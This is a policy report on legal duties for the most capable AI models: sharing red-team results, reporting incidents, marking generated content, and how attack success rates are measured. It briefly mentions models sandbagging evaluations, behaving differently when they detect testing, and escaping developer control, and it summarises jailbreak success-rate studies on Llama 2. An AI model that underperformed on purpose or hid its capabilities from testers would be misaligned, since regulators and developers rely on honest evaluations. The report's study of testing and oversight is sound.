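# Extra duties for systemic-risk AI models: sharing red-team results, reporting incidents and marking generated content

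## Which models carry systemic risk, and where the three duties came from

Foundation models are AI models that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks, from writing software to answering medical questions. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in 2021, and EU law uses "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on foundation models, as do thousands of products from companies that have never trained a model.

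Since 2023, governments have proposed special duties for developers of the most capable foundation models, and three recur in most of the proposals. Developers should share what they learn from red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully or show dangerous capabilities. They should report incidents and keep channels open for staff, users and outside researchers to report problems. They should also make AI-generated content traceable to its source, for instance with a watermark, a hidden signal that a detector can find.

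The early proposals mostly treated the three duties as one package for the top models, but the laws that followed separated them. Since August 2025, *Article 55* of the EU AI Act has required providers of models "with systemic risk", a small top tier, to carry out adversarial testing and report incidents. (A provider is the company that develops a model or system and places it on the market.) A separate article requires providers of generative systems of any size to mark generated content.

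### What systemic risk means

Under Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of some general-purpose AI models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which here means from one model into the many products that other companies build on it.

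The definition covers only risks "specific to" high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A fraudster can make a convincing fake photograph with a small image model that runs on a laptop, so on a plain reading that harm is not specific to the most capable models, however common it becomes. Expert-level help with a biological weapon fits the definition much better. Because the tier is partly relative to the most advanced models, capabilities that count as high-impact in one year may be ordinary two years later.

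US lawmakers chose a narrower term, catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act, a pending federal bill, sets the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as giving weapons help that is not otherwise publicly available, or escaping its developer's control. California's law defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. A slow erosion of fundamental rights could therefore count as a systemic risk under EU law but not as a catastrophic risk under California's.

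### The thresholds

Because capabilities are hard to measure and easily disputed, EU negotiators added a threshold based on training compute. Kutterer (2024) described it in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a month after the political deal. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Under Article 52 of the final Act, a provider whose model meets this condition must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can accept or reject the argument.

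The figure is a total, not a speed. For a standard language model, engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The factor of 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10^25 and exceeds it. 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining some 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would reach 10^25 in about a month.

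The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Kutterer lists some of the factors the Commission may consider: the model's number of parameters, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its reach. A model is legally presumed to have wide reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, a figure that also appears in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms.

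The Commission may change the threshold as technology changes, but whether it should go up or down is unclear. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so the threshold should fall if the aim is to cover models above a fixed level of danger. But the most advanced models keep using more compute, so the threshold should rise if the tier is meant only for them. In December 2023, outside estimates put GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models above 10^25. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30.

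California and New York set a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a range of tasks. Such a model is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, the first of these laws, uses the same threshold, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. The largest Llama 3.1 model falls between the EU and state thresholds, so the EU presumes that it carries systemic risk, but neither state counts it as a frontier model.

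The states then add a second test, based on company size. A "large frontier developer" has more than $500 million in annual revenue and must meet the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's original bill counted only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor's amendments dropped that test and replaced a compute-based definition of "large" with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois also uses $500 million, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports.

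A revenue test protects small firms from paperwork, but revenue is an odd measure of danger. A lab with billions from investors but few paying customers could train one of the strongest models and stay out of the upper tier. The FRONTIER Act would narrow that gap by also counting AI development spending. Its "large" tier would start at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and its "very large" tier at $5 billion and $10 billion, respectively. The bill would let officials raise these thresholds by rule. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists no power to lower them.

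The rules also differ on models that never reach the market. The EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The FRONTIER Act would apply as soon as a company started training a model above the threshold, and it would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from purely internal use. California's law also covers internal use by large developers.

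### Why governments want the information

The case for all three duties starts from the fact that developers know more about their models than governments or the public do. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts invited by OpenAI tested the model on subjects including chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Governments had no right to see any of the results, and the public saw only what OpenAI chose to publish.

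*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argued that regulators need information about how models are developed as well as about finished products, because dangerous capabilities can emerge without anyone planning them and safeguards can fail after release. Red-team results would inform regulators before release, and incident reports would do so afterwards, when the developer holds the usage logs and is often the first to see a pattern of misuse.

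The argument is weakened by the fact that developers often do not know the risks themselves. A duty to share test results reveals only what the tests found, and it could discourage testing, since a company that must report bad results has a reason not to look for them. One answer is to require testing as well as sharing. Companies also object that the results contain trade secrets, and that a detailed account of how to get weapons advice out of a model is itself dangerous. The EU AI Act partly addresses these objections by applying its confidentiality rules to whatever officials obtain under Article 55.

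The duty to mark generated content addresses a different gap in knowledge. The provider knows that an image is synthetic, but someone who later sees it online may have no way to tell. This is true of every image generator, whatever its quality or size, so there was less reason to tie marking to the most capable models, although the first proposals did so.

### The proposals of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to carry out internal and external red-teaming, and to share information about risks and dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments. They would encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, for example through bounties, but they did not commit to notifying anyone of incidents. They would also develop watermarks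 or other tools that record where content came from, for sound and images but not for text. Most of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, judged against GPT-4, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2, among others. Read literally, they therefore allowed the companies to leave the output of their existing image generators unmarked.

The G7 governments followed on 30 October 2023 with the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a list of eleven voluntary actions for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems". The code covers all three duties. It calls for red-teaming throughout a system's life, for sharing information and reporting incidents to governments, industry, civil society and academia, and for watermarking or similar techniques where technically feasible. It went further than the White House commitments by explicitly mentioning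 incidents. It gave no compute threshold, so companies could decide whether their systems were among the "most advanced".

On the same day, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which did have legal force. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the government demand information from industry, to require developers of "dual-use foundation models" to give federal officials their red-team test results. The interim threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The 10^26 threshold in the state laws comes from this order.

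The order required companies to share the results of any red-team tests they chose to run, but it did not require them to run any. It set up no general incident-reporting duty for these developers. It only told the Commerce Department to study techniques for marking generated content and write guidance, chiefly so that federal agencies could label their own content. The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly but never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. After that, no American law required developers to report on frontier models as such until California's governor signed SB 53 eight months later.

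In 2021 the European Commission instead proposed sorting AI systems by what people used them for, and it estimated that strict rules would reach 5% to 15% of applications. Companies that supplied the underlying models would have had little to do except cooperate with their customers. Kutterer describes how the proposal then changed. One Council presidency left general-purpose AI out, the next put it back in, and the member states fixed their position on 6 December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. The European Parliament had more time to react, and its June 2023 text put testing and design duties on all foundation models, whatever their size. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected and asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules.

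The deal of 8 December 2023 was a compromise between these positions. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, including how it was tested and the results. Only providers of systemic-risk models have to evaluate and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure their models against theft.

### How the final EU law split the package

The first two duties come from Article 55. Providers of systemic-risk models must carry out adversarial testing and document it. They must also track serious incidents and report relevant information about them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. Article 55 doesn't require providers to report their test results. Those reach the AI Office by other routes, mainly the Model Report that signatories of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice have agreed to submit.

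The duty to mark generated content is in Article 50. Providers of AI systems that generate synthetic sound, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. The article has no compute threshold or revenue test, so it covers a five-person start-up with a face-swapping app as well as Google. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing.

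The split follows the EU AI Act's distinction between a model and a system. A general-purpose AI model is the trained core, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many different applications. An AI system is the working whole that takes an input and produces an output, such as a prediction, a decision or a piece of content. For example, GPT-4 is a model, while ChatGPT, with its interface, filters and web connection, is a system. A company may provide both, or build a system on another company's model.

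It makes sense to apply the testing duty to models. If a model can help plan an attack, every product built on it inherits the problem. Having ten thousand downstream companies look for it separately would be wasteful, and most of them couldn't do it competently. This reasoning applies less well to marking generated content, because content reaches the public through systems and even a weak model can produce a harmful fake.

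The line between duties on models and duties on systems is less clear in practice. Some watermarking methods change how the model itself picks words or pixels, so a small company may depend on its supplier to comply. The Act's recitals take this into account and allow for marking at the model level. Incident reporting has the reverse problem. Incidents happen in systems, often in a customer's product, but Article 55 requires the model provider to report them, and that provider may see only part of what happened.

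California divides the duties in a similar way, but through separate statutes. SB 53 deals with frontier models and incidents, while the AI Transparency Act deals with marking and covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users. China has no compute tier. Its August 2023 rules require a security assessment from generative services that can influence public opinion, and further rules, in force since September 2025, require services that generate or spread AI-generated content to label it.

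### The laws in December 2026

Of the three state laws on frontier models, only California's is in force. New York's governor approved the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, it is the first state AI law to require independent audits. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, since developers will not build a separate model for each state.

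The federal government has tried for a year to displace such laws, but Congress has not yet passed a statute to do so. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these moves and reports EPIC's argument that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state law. EPIC is surely right about the president, because an executive order can direct lawsuits and withhold some money but cannot repeal a state statute.

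Congress could override state AI laws, and several drafts would do so. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft with a three-year ban on certain state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft paired the ban with federal rules on transparency and incident reporting, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The two representatives' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in frontier-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill's restrictions do not cover content marking, so state marking laws would probably survive.

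The bill may still change. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. Democrats take over the House in January. Senate negotiators have been working on a bill that would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, noted that no text was public in mid-September.

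| Law | Duties | Who it covers | Start date | Federal move to override it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Testing, incident reporting | Systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Not applicable |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Marking | Generative systems of any size | 2 August 2026, with a grace period for systems already on the market | Not applicable |
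| California SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments, incident reporting | Models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | 1 January 2026 | FRONTIER Act, pending |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reporting | Same lines as California | 1 January 2027 | FRONTIER Act, pending |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus independent audits | Frontier models; more duties above $500 million revenue | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | FRONTIER Act, pending |
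| China's labelling measures | Marking | Services that generate or spread AI content, with no compute line | 1 September 2025 | Not applicable |

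## How red-team results reach a regulator

Article 55 doesn't require providers to submit their test results, so the AI Office gets them mainly through the Code of Practice's Model Report. Suppose a company has trained a model above the EU's compute threshold and wants to know whether the model could help someone break into a corporate network. Its red team builds a simulated network and has the model attack it 100 times. The version meant for customers, which the company has trained to refuse such requests, gets in 4 times, while a version without that training gets in 31 times.

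### The duty to test and document

Under Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, the company must evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. *Recital 114* adds that providers should do this especially before the model first goes on the market, and that the testers may be the company's own staff or independent outsiders. A recital helps courts interpret an article but creates no duty of its own, so the Act alone does not require the company to use outside testers.

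Annex XI of the Act requires the documentation to include evaluation results, the criteria and metrics behind them and, where applicable, a detailed description of red-teaming measures, according to the online copy kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Article 53 requires the company to keep this file up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. The company must write down that its model got in 31 times, but it could keep the file to itself until the AI Office asks for it.

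Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to send their results without waiting for a request. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers test results, and Meta has not signed. A provider that stays outside the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", but Article 55 does not specify what those are.

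### What the Model Report contains

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the Code's full text on the Model Report. Before writing the report, the company must test the model in a way that brings out what it can do, which the Code calls elicitation. A model that refuses to hack will score close to zero on a hacking test, whatever its ability, and a determined attacker may get around the refusals.

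Appendix 3.2 of the Code sets two minimum standards. The company must put at least as much skill into drawing out the capability being tested as the attackers it is worried about would, and it must give the model the tools that customers will give it. If customers will connect the model to a web browser and a code editor, a test in a bare chat window is not enough. The company must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. In practice, testers write better prompts, allow the model more computing time, fine-tune it, or use a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse.

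Measure 7.3 of the Code requires the Model Report to include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". For each evaluation, the company must describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and say how the scores compare across versions of the model and, where applicable, with human performance. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. The AI Office would see both the 4 and the 31, which matters because the 4 depends on safeguards that someone may later defeat.

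The company must also attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge for themselves what a "success" or a "failure" looked like. Five is a small number. If 5 of the 100 transcripts contained something alarming that the scoring missed, the chance that a random five would include at least one of them is

1 − (95 × 94 × 93 × 92 × 91) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 23%

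The AI Office would need about 45 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The Code lets it ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, and the company must in any case include transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk. But the company can include those transcripts only if it has noticed them.

Other parts of the Model Report put the results in context. Under Measure 7.2, the company must justify in detail why it considers the risk acceptable, and state the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The company also has to outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

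In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Code specifies the stages at which providers must disclose information but lets them decide what is "relevant" and how to describe it. One of her examples comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the public document that accompanied the model. When Astra refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is a cautious choice because it errs toward overstating the model's ability. Another company could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for an identical model. Measure 7.3 would require that company to describe its scoring, so an attentive official could notice the difference, but nothing requires the two companies to score the same way. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office be responsible for a public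 list of the points where such judgments arise. Providers would then have to say what they chose at each one.

Catching such differences takes staff. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 people, 38 of them on its AI safety team, and that the Commission has asked for another 38 under the 2027 budget. In 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter recommended that the safety unit alone have 100 people. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. A team of 38 can read the reports of 15 companies, but repeating their tests is far more work, since the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

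### When the results arrive

Under Measure 7.7, the company must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It may not redact anything unless national security law requires it. The company does not need the AI Office's approval or a reply before launching the model.

The company may also deliver the report up to 15 business days (about three weeks) late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. In that case, the company must send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The interim report doesn't have to include the evaluation results under Measure 7.3, so customers could be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office learned that one version had broken in 31 times, unless the company mentioned this among its reasons.

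After that, Measure 7.6 requires the company to update its report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. This might be a serious incident, a near miss, a new tool that makes the model more capable, or a better test that shows the old one was inaccurate. If the company changes the model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. It must give each update to the AI Office within five business days of signing it off.

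The company must also update its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Leading companies now release models so often that replacement may make these updates rare.

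All of these deadlines run from the date the model is placed on the market. A company that uses a powerful model only internally has no such date and so no Model Report to deliver, even if its staff use the model every day.

### Outside evaluators

The Code is stricter than the Act about who tests the model. Appendix 3.5 requires testing by independent external evaluators as well as the company's own team. To count as independent, evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. They also need expertise in the particular risk, suitable security and, if they will see trade secrets, an agreement to protect those secrets.

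A company may do without external evaluators in two cases. One is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, and the company must know it well. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. It must also create no foreseeable new route to harm. A cheaper, smaller version of an existing model could qualify. A new flagship rarely will, because it normally beats its predecessor on these benchmarks.

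The other exception applies when the company looked for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception looks easier to abuse, because a company could advertise a contract with poor pay and an impossible schedule, then record that nobody suitable came forward. It would at least have to justify this to the AI Office in its Model Report, as Measure 7.4 requires.

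Evaluators are entitled to adequate access, information, time and resources. Where appropriate, this can include the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), its internal activations, the version with the fewest safeguards, the system prompt, past test results and help from the company's engineers. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their express permission, because it could use them to train the model to do well on the test.

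The evaluators' reports go to the AI Office with the Model Report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators keep control over publication. The company can also have them send details of their access directly to the AI Office. After the model's release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access for further study under Measure 3.5, again with an exception for similarly safe models. It normally cannot delay what they publish by more than 30 business days.

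### What the public sees

The public gets much less information than the regulator. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, and signatories may remove commercially sensitive information or anything that would weaken the safeguards. They need not publish anything for a similarly safe model. A company could probably comply by stating, without giving any figures, that the model showed some ability to attack networks and that safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

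Transcripts of successful attacks are better kept private. But publishing the figures 4 and 31 would not help an attacker, and it would let outside researchers compare one company's model with another's. Leading companies do publish long system cards with many such figures, though the Code allows them to publish less.

### Published summaries under US state laws

California relies mainly on publication. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to post a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. On that last item, a developer that used no outside evaluators only has to say so.

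Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

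So a Californian and a European would read roughly the same thing about the invented model, but the AI Office would have the results, the method and the samples, while California's officials would have the summary on the website. Unlike the Code, California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developers set. This covers some of what the EU misses by waiting for market release.

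New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks. A framework describes how a company intends to test its models, so it can be complete and accurate without including any test results.

### Testing by government institutes

The US and UK have mostly taken a different approach, with government scientists testing the models themselves. Since President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the US government's access to models has depended on agreements with developers. The main US testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its predecessor, the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The government added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

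An executive order of 2 June 2026 then asked companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026). The order states that the process is voluntary and creates no licensing or approval requirement (Built In, *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). It also gave CAISI no role, and the Commerce Department would not tell Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter why.

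The public cannot easily judge how well this works. Forlini (2026) reported in *Baffling* that in August the White House reviewed a draft framework for the testing with several companies and had no plans to publish it. Only companies that might take part would know the details, so an outsider would not know which risks the government tests for or what result would worry it.

Britain's AI Security Institute has no AI law to enforce, but it has published some of its findings. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and reported that the model "reaches a similar level of performance" on cyber tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*. A government that runs its own tests does not have to trust the company's scoring, as it would when reading a Model Report. But it sees only the models that companies choose to submit. Martino Lena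 notes that Anthropic did not give the British institute Mythos 5.1 before release. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators, a decision that was also voluntary.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

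The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. Stan points out that no deadline applies to the auditors' work, so a company could meet every date without an auditor having examined anything.

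None of these dated commitments involves sharing test results with the government, other companies or the public. The only body on the list assigned to review compliance is the company's own board committee. The new commitments are weaker on this point than those of July 2023, when companies promised to share information with governments about dangerous capabilities. If the company in the example signed the Accord, its auditor might learn that the model got in 31 times, but the company would not have to tell any official.

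The choice of auditor matters more when nobody else sees the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would profit from stricter rules on who may do the work. Her question is still fair, because the EU Code defines an independent evaluator, while the White House's list of deadlines uses only the word "external".

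| Route | What changes hands | Who sees it | When | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | All relevant test results, methods, random samples and available outside reports | AI Office | By market release, or up to 15 business days later | Voluntary Code, backed by a legal duty to test and document |
| EU public summary | High-level results and safeguards | Anyone | No fixed date | Signatories only, where necessary |
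| California transparency report | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Anyone | By release | Binding on large developers |
| California internal-use summary | Summary of assessments of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Binding on large developers |
| US federal testing | Access to the model | Government testers | Up to 30 days before release, under the June order | Voluntary |
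| UK AI Security Institute | Access to the model | The institute, and the public if it publishes | When the company agrees | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Not specified | External auditor and board committee | Auditor in place by 31 December 2026; no date for findings | Voluntary |
| EU cybersecurity agency's access to models | Access to the model | The agency | When the company agrees | Voluntary so far |

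### The EU's dispute with Anthropic over Mythos

The arrangement in the table's last row took months to negotiate. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in early April 2026 and limited it to selected technology and security companies, under its Project Glasswing programme, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute could test the model, but The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that no EU body could, although the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had formally requested access, its spokesman avoided the question.

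George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led OpenAI's talks with the Commission, wrote to offer it access to a new cyber model, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The offer came shortly after Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The Commission welcomed OpenAI's offer but had not yet decided which of its bodies would use the model or how to keep it secure.

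The EU had little power to insist. The AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August. It was also unclear whether Anthropic owed it a Model Report, since that duty depends on placing a model on the EU market and Anthropic had offered Mythos only to chosen partners. The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told the Parliament that she hoped Anthropic would follow the Code if it released Mythos to the general public. A company whose model worries governments can therefore delay having to report on it by releasing it narrowly. Since a narrow release may also be the safest way to handle such a model, the regulator may hear later from companies that are more cautious about access.

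Commission officials planned to travel to San Francisco on 28 May, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Dubois and Murgia's *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic had offered access by 1 June, though ENISA said the two sides were still settling the conditions. In June Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, to approved partners. ENISA got access in September, three months after those partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express.

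By then the Commission could demand access to a model for evaluation and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Its spokesman instead credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic for the access. The new powers may have helped the talks, but Anthropic had made its offer two months before they took effect. The access also went to ENISA, which can study how well Mythos 5 attacks computer systems but does not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has since proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, which would let officials see a model before its developer had decided to release it.

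## How much red-team results reveal

An official at the AI Office reads in a Model Report that a company's model, with its safeguards on, broke into a simulated corporate network in 4 of 100 attempts. The official can't judge how dangerous the model is from that figure alone. A real attacker may get more than one try, a better red team might have succeeded 20 times, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested.

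### What an attack success rate measures

Red teams usually summarise their work as an attack success rate. The name is slightly misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out. Most published rates count goals, such as getting the model to help with a phishing site, and many teams count a goal as achieved if any one of their tries works. A team can then raise its rate just by trying more often. If tries are independent and each works with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries works is

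1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 4% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 17 tries and an 87% chance in 50. Two red teams could therefore correctly report 4% and 87% for the same model, if one measured success per try and the other measured success within 50 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave two attack methods very different numbers of tries. Against a version of Meta's Llama 2, one method succeeded on 89% of goals with 392 responses per goal, and the other succeeded on 31% with one response per goal. In the team's own experiments on Llama 2, single tries worked about 20% of the time under most settings. In a separate experiment with a different set of requests, they succeeded on 83% of requests just by trying each one 50 times. An earlier study had tested 17 specialised methods on the same model. The best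 scored 88% and most scored below 60%, though the comparison is rough because the two teams did not use an identical judge.

The judge is the person, or more often the software, that decides whether an attack worked. Its mistakes feed straight into the result:

measured rate = (share of real successes it catches × true rate) + (share of failed attacks it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks on each of two models succeed, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, it reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. False alarms matter even more when successful attacks are rare. If the true success rate is 0.1%, a judge that catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 2% of failed ones will report about 2.1%, roughly twenty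 times too high.

The test requests can be faulty too. An earlier study reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests and judged that answering would clearly break the policy in only one case. They considered seven borderline and two harmless.

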